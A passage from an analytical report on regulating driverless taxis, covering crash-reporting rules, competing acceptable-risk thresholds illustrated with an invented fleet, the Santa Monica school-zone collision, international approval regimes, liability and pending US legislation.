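| Cars stranded in a traffic lane | Monthly | Quarterly |
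| Hard braking | Monthly | Not required |

The state previously did not require commercial operators to report crashes, although they did so anyway. The new requirement would continue even if NHTSA ended its order.

The definitions leave out a lot. Hard braking counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes many city streets. A stopped car counts as stranded only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company was on hold for 53 minutes. Many of those cars eventually drove on by themselves, so they wouldn't count as stranded under the new rule, however long they had blocked the road.

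Since July 2026, police in California have been able to give a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly paper points out that the notices carry no set penalty and that police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The DMV therefore relies on companies to report their own violations. A simple fix would be for police to send the DMV a copy directly, so it could check that companies had passed on every notice.

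California also requires companies to train and license their remote staff, but its regular reports don't include how often cars request help or how long they wait for it.

### A permanent federal rule

The federal order is easier to withdraw than a regulation. In early 2025 some people expected NHTSA to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Mondaq reported that the agency has announced plans to propose a rule that would make the reporting permanent. Under its current text, the order remains in force for three years from April 2025, though Mondaq gave April 2026 as the expiry date.

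A rule that only copied the present order would protect crash reporting but wouldn't make crash rates easier to calculate. The most useful addition would be monthly mileage by state. Companies already know this figure, and disclosing it would tell competitors little they couldn't estimate from the size of the fleet.

### The figures an outside judge needs

- Miles driven each month by city, type of road and software release, with driverless and supervised miles separate, and a note of how many had passengers on board.
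- Every crash, including minor contacts below the federal threshold, with the speeds, the injuries and which vehicle struck the other.
- A narrative of each crash that continues until the car has stopped for good, and names who or what was driving at each stage, including remote staff.
- Requests for remote help per 1,000 miles, the longest waits in the busiest hour, and the number of wrong answers.
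- Stops of more than two minutes in a traffic lane, even if the car later drove on by itself.
- Hard braking per 1,000 miles at every speed limit, for commercial services as well as test cars.
- Traffic violations, alongside the number of school buses, closures or red lights the cars met.
- Near misses, under a definition that the regulator sets and applies to every company.
- Corrections to earlier reports, with the old version still available and the reason for each change.

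## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Even if an operator published all the relevant data, a regulator would still have to decide how low the risk must be. Campaigners, researchers and lawmakers have proposed several thresholds, and the same fleet can meet some of them but not others.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives a billion miles a year in one city. The table compares the number of people killed or seriously injured in its crashes with the number expected if human drivers drove the same miles on the same streets.

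| People killed or seriously injured in a year | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| In vehicles, by day | 105 | 7 |
| On foot or cycling, by day | 15 | 5 |
| In vehicles, at night | 65 | 8 |
| On foot or cycling, at night | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 60 |

In this invented example, the software drives very well by day, but at night it often fails to notice people in dark clothing. Robotaxis that had run a red light harmed six of the 60 victims, two of those six by day.

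### Safer than the driving it replaces

The least demanding test is a positive risk balance, which requires the fleet to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. A German government ethics commission set out the idea in 2017, writing that licensing automated cars is unjustifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm" compared with human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that German carmakers in particular have adopted it as their guide. The invented fleet passes easily because it harms 140 fewer people a year.

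A fleet can pass this test even if its software drives worse than a person would. Suppose human drivers in the same new cars, with automatic emergency braking, would have harmed only 50 people. The robotaxis' total of 60 is a large improvement on the city's mix of old and new cars, but the automation itself has made things worse. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by the researcher Noah Goodall, who estimated that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. The subsidy matters to an insurer deciding whether to charge less when the software is driving, though a city official comparing robotaxis with existing traffic can reasonably ignore it.

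### Ten times safer

In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, a US campaign group founded by bereaved relatives and crash survivors, proposed a much stricter test in *Safety First, Always*, called the Gain and Guard Rule. Before a company runs a full commercial service, its vehicles must have no more than a tenth of the human rates of deaths, injuries and crashes, averaged over all the conditions in which they may drive (the gain). They must also be no worse than human drivers in any one set of conditions (the guard).

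The invented fleet is only 3.3 times safer than human drivers, so it fails the first part. It passes the second if the regulator treats day and night as the two sets of conditions, because even at night the total falls from 80 people to 48. The second part applies to conditions, so it can miss a rise in harm to one group of people. The framework also requires cars to detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device, but this requirement could also miss a fault in detecting people in dark clothing.

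Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, defends the high threshold in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026). He compares the usual standard to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. His model is commercial aviation, which he says is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile, and he wants the threshold for cars to rise eventually to 100 times. Aviation shows how much safety a society can get by insisting on it, but airliners fly in controlled airspace, while even a perfect robotaxi has to share the road with drunk drivers.

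*Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by Andrew Miller in the newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that the threshold is realistic because Waymo already meets it. Miller discloses that he contributed to the framework and has endorsed it. The threshold is a 90% reduction in injuries and crashes as well as deaths, and Waymo meets it for only one of the outcomes it reports.

| Waymo's results through June 2026 | Reduction | Times safer |
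|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 19 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 82% | 5.5 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 5.6 |

The 95% reduction has an interval of 85% to 99%, or roughly 7 to 100 times safer, so even that result could fall short. To meet the standard for injuries, Waymo could have had no more than 102 injury crashes, but it had 183. Of those, 88 were rear-end collisions, which alone would make up most of the 102 allowed, and in most of them the Waymo was probably the vehicle in front.

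A low death rate is even harder to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 2.7 billion miles without a death to show that its death rate is at most a tenth of the national one. A fleet with a rate of exactly a tenth would average three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of none.

The framework allows for companies that fall short. It has five stages, from simulation to full service, and a regulator decides when a company moves up. According to Changing Lanes, pilot services could run under supervision at example thresholds of two and four times safer. The invented fleet would qualify for the first and Waymo, on injuries, for the second. The rule's effect on the public therefore depends largely on how large a pilot may be. If Waymo's 4,000 cars count as a pilot, the rule does little harm. If they don't, it would remove a service that prevents most of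 the injuries human drivers would have caused.

Miller's own main objection is to the guard, because there may be too little data to judge any one set of conditions. Suppose a fleet has driven 5 million miles in snow. At Waymo's human baseline, people would have about one serious crash over that distance, so a fleet twice as dangerous would still have a 12% chance of having none. He suggests counting more common events instead, such as injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations. That would help, because human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes over the same 5 million miles, and we could conclude with 95% confidence that a fleet with 11 or fewer was no worse.

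### The cost of waiting

The opposite worry is that a high threshold keeps useful cars off the road. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled US road deaths under 500 combinations of assumptions about how fast automated cars improve and how fast people adopt them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Launch when slightly safer | Launch when nearly perfect |
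|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the model, launching early saved more lives than launching later in most scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term. This is because the early launch starts saving lives 20 years sooner, and because the model assumes that cars improve faster the more they drive.

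The invented fleet shows the same effect. Suppose the company needs five years to cut the number of people its cars harm from 60 a year to 20. If it launches now and improves steadily, its cars harm 200 people over the five years (60 + 50 + 40 + 30 + 20). If it waits, human drivers harm 1,000 people over the same miles.

RAND's conclusion depends on a long delay. If engineers could fix the fault with dark clothing in six months of supervised testing, waiting for the repair would lead to about 70 deaths, which is serious but far fewer than 800. RAND also assumes that someone can recognise a car that is 10% safer. Under the formula that Kalra and Susan Paddock used in 2016, proving a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles of driving, so a company would have to launch its cars before it could find out whether they were 10% safer.

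Kalra didn't recommend launching at 10%. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between". (Her husband co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.) Waymo opened a small taxi service in 2020 and expanded it for six years, which fits neither scenario. Its software learned from driverless miles while few people were exposed to its mistakes. A regulator can get much of the benefit RAND described by limiting the size of a service instead of fully approving or refusing it.

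### When one group bears the risk

The hypothetical fleet harms 70% fewer people in total, but it harms 45 pedestrians and cyclists instead of 30, an increase of 50%. At night, the number of pedestrians and cyclists harmed rises from 15 to 40. People in vehicles get most of the benefit, while the added risk falls on people who may never have ridden in a robotaxi.

Koopman and Widen would add constraints to a positive risk balance, including one that forbids shifting risk onto vulnerable people. The European Commission's ethics experts made a similar recommendation in 2020, as did the Law Commissions of England and Scotland in 2022.

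The ban on negligent driving follows the way courts judge human drivers, which is on the facts of the crash. Someone who has saved 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Human drivers in the invented city may well run more red lights than the robotaxis do, but that would be no defence in the six cases where a robotaxi ran one and harmed somebody.

They also want companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, and an auditor can check compliance before launch. The US has never required carmakers to follow those standards, although other industries whose failures can kill people commonly follow such standards.

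In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman tests the case against judging safety by total deaths. He gives an extreme example in which automated cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject this, and he is probably right, but that doesn't show that the public should reject it. The 30,000 people saved have families too, and someone who cares only about the number of deaths can reply that the public would be making a terrible mistake.

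In practice a regulator rarely has to choose between the whole service and none of it. The invented fleet could run only by day.

| Test | Day and night | Daylight only |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Pass (200 to 60) | Pass (120 to 12) |
| Ten times safer on average | Fail (3.3 times) | Pass (10 times) |
| No worse in any set of conditions | Pass | Pass |
| No added risk to people on foot or cycling | Fail (30 to 45) | Pass (15 to 5) |
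| No negligent driving | Fail (6 victims) | Fail (2 victims) |
| Launch once slightly safer | Pass | Pass |

The daylight service still saves 108 of the 140 people. It still has to stop running red lights, but engineers can work on that specific fault. Under the restriction, human drivers will harm 32 more people a year at night than the robotaxis would. A regulator can defend that for the months a repair takes, because the restriction spares 25 pedestrians and cyclists and gives the company a strong reason to finish the repair. If the repair took a decade, the case for opening at night would be much harder to dismiss.

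### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and hurried across the road. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

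*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that the National Transportation Safety Board released in March, describes a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. The car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. The Board has not yet determined the probable cause of the collision.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. By the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so by these figures the Waymo hit her with less than a fifth of the energy, which may have spared her a much worse injury. But the Board's account confirms only the 17 mph. The impact speed is Waymo's own figure, and Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser,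 told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that the company should release the video.

Tests based on totals are of little use in judging this crash. It adds one minor injury to Waymo's count, and the company's injury rate stays far below the human one. A single crash also can't show that Waymo has shifted risk onto children, because that would require knowing the rate at which human drivers hit children near schools. The remaining question is whether the car drove carefully enough.

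### An average driver or a careful one

The attentive driver in Waymo's model is already going 17 mph when the child appears, so the comparison measures only reactions. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) argues that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before any child appeared, because drivers should expect children to run out between cars at drop-off time. He told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

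Slowing down earlier could have prevented the collision. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so braking from 17 mph to 6 takes the same distance as stopping completely from just under 16 (17² − 6² = 253, and 15.9² = 253). If the Waymo had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped just short of the girl. The slower human in Waymo's model would also have stopped in time from about 12 mph, assuming hard braking. The girl was crossing from the car's left and had nearly reached its right-hand side, so a car arriving a moment later might have missed her.

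A defender of Waymo can answer that few human drivers go that slowly. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes a researcher who pointed out that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving through school zones. There is also a risk of judging the crash by hindsight, since a driver can't crawl past every parked car in a city. But this crash happened outside a school at drop-off time, and the Waymo had just delivered a passenger there.

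NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation, five days after the crash, into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the place and the children nearby. The agency is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they obey the posted speed limits there, and what this car did after the impact. The agency's early description mentions double-parked vehicles and a crossing guard. The Board later saw from video that the girl had stepped out of a queue at a stop sign. Under either description, a driver had reason to slow down before she appeared.

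It is useful to compare an automated vehicle with both the average driver and a careful driver, but for different decisions. A city deciding whether to admit a robotaxi service needs the comparison with average drivers, because those are the drivers the robotaxis will replace. An investigator judging a single crash should compare the vehicle with a careful driver, as a court would for a person. California law, for example, already forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even below the posted limit.

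Waymo could test for this kind of caution without waiting for another child to run out. It could record its cars' speeds past a few hundred school drop-offs and compare them with the speeds of school bus drivers and other professionals on the same streets. If its cars pass a crowded kerb at 17 mph where most of the professionals choose 11, its engineers need to make the cars slow down more.

### Who decides in the United States

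Federal law uses none of the numerical tests. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards that mostly concern equipment, so no federal official approves a car's driving before it carries passengers.

NHTSA's main power is to seek a recall after launch. Koopman and Widen explain that in practice the agency uses recalls against particular features and behaviours. It could pursue a fault like the invented fleet's trouble with dark clothing, however good the fleet's total. A fleet that crashed twice as often as human drivers, but in no particular pattern, would be much harder to act against because there would be no specific defect to name.

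#### The Cybercab audit

Tesla's Cybercab, which lacks manual controls, tests the limits of self-certification because some federal standards assume that a car has mirrors and a brake pedal. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, asked NHTSA for an exemption and received it in July 2026. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard, and NHTSA opened an audit on the day the service began. An exemption normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, which may be one reason Tesla did not seek one.

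Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thought the audit was probably a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), a hostile article, quotes her view that the Zoox case had made clear which route the agency expects companies to take. The agency sent Tesla 21 questions. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) found that the public version of Tesla's answers contains no information.

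The rules may change before the audit matters much. According to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026), NHTSA has begun eight revisions of its standards, including those on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes the proposal to drop the pedal, which is sensible because no passenger would use it.

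#### The school-zone petition

Anyone can petition NHTSA to look for a defect. On 23 September 2026 the agency received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It opened a review on 9 October covering about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The agency has to either deny the petition or grant it, which would lead to a full investigation.

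Three videos can't show how often the cars speed. But the petition concerns behaviour that the law already forbids, so the agency doesn't need a crash rate to act on it. It can ask Tesla for the cars' speeds in every school zone they have driven through, which would show how often they speed far sooner than waiting for injuries would.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing federal safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

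#### California's permits

California judges whether the risk is acceptable both before and after launch. Its motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial use. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission. The state sets no maximum crash rate. Officials judge the company's evidence, and they can suspend or narrow a permit if the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk, as they did with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. This let them stop a specific danger without closing a service that was reducing injuries on city streets.

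### Britain, the UN and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for the roads to be safer overall than they would be without them. The Act combines a test of driving quality with a positive risk balance. The transport secretary must authorise each type of vehicle before anyone may use it as self-driving. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and has provided for pilot passenger services before then.

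Changing Lanes objects to a standard based on human driving because human driving causes more than 40,000 US deaths a year. That figure covers all drivers, including drunk, speeding and distracted ones, so it is an argument against using the average driver as the standard. The careful driver is a considerably stricter standard, but somebody has to decide what such a driver would have done outside the school in Santa Monica, and two reasonable people could give different speeds.

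The UN's level 3 rules, Regulation 157, similarly require a system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. Countries that apply the rules check a vehicle type before manufacturers can sell it. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, which would include audits of the company's safety management and safety case as well as driving tests. Each country applies such rules through its own approvals, and UN approval of a vehicle doesn't by itself let a company open a taxi service in a particular city. The United States isn't part of this approval system.

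China relies on permits for particular companies, vehicles and places. National ministries run pilot schemes, while cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen have their own rules for driverless cars. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two level 3 models for limited use, one at up to 80 km/h on named roads in Beijing and the other at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing. These permits set detailed operating conditions, but they don't give the public a crash rate to judge the cars against.

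| | Main test | Who applies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Equipment standards | The manufacturer, with checks by NHTSA | Before sale, then by audit |
| US federal government | No unreasonable risk from a defect | NHTSA | After launch |
| California | No unreasonable risk to the public | Motor vehicle department, with a separate permit for paid rides | Before and after launch |
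| Britain | Careful and competent driver, and safer roads overall | Transport secretary | Before and after launch, once in force |
| UN Regulation 157 | Competent and careful driver | National approval authorities | Before sale |
| China | Conditions of each permit | National ministries and cities | Before and after launch |

### Who is liable when nobody is driving

Somebody hit by a driverless taxi in the US will normally claim against the company that runs it, but the legal basis for the claim is less settled. Under product liability, the victim has to show that the vehicle or its software was defective, which can require expensive experts and access to the company's data. Under ordinary negligence, the victim only has to show that the car drove badly, for example by running a red light.

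Koopman and Widen want victims to have both options. They propose that courts hold the computer to the standard of a human driver and hold the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. This matters most for private cars. In one example, a man sleeps in a reclining seat, as the manufacturer has invited him to, while his car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. US law doesn't clearly protect him from blame, even though he could have done nothing to prevent the crash.

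British law is clearer about who is liable. Under a 2018 law, when a car that is driving itself causes a crash, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under the 2024 Act, a person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and a named company is answerable for it. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a car with no driver is liable for a crash and can then pursue the manufacturer if a defect caused it.

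Families for Safe Streets proposes an industry-wide fund that would compensate victims immediately, up to a fixed amount, without proof of fault. The companies would argue about their shares later. Changing Lanes supports automatic payment but objects to pooling the costs. Suppose two companies have equal market shares, but one causes $1 million of harm and the other $9 million. If they contribute by market share, each pays $5 million, and the safer company subsidises the more dangerous one. Families for Safe Streets suggests adjusting contributions for each company's claims record, which would fix this if the adjustment were large enough. Requiring each company to carry its own insurance would be simpler.

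Insurers set their own threshold based on the expected cost of claims. According to Axios, the online insurer Lemonade studied Tesla's data and concluded that Full Self-Driving justified a 50% cut in rates. This is some evidence that the system is safe, because Lemonade could lose money if it is wrong. But an insurer can also profit from such a discount if the owners who use the system were already careful drivers.

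### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace much of this arrangement. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set federal safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and let manufacturers build cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on 10 February to send the bill to the full committee, the last action recorded in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

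The bill relies on safety cases. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained at a hearing on the draft that companies wouldn't routinely have to submit them to NHTSA, as Smart Cities Dive reported. If Congress overrode California's permits without fixing that, the country could lose its main check before launch and be left relying on safety cases that no regulator had read.

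A separate highway bill has wider support but covers only commercial vehicles such as trucks. It passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A month later, Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026) reported that the bill had stalled over other issues, including rail safety and fees for electric vehicles. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
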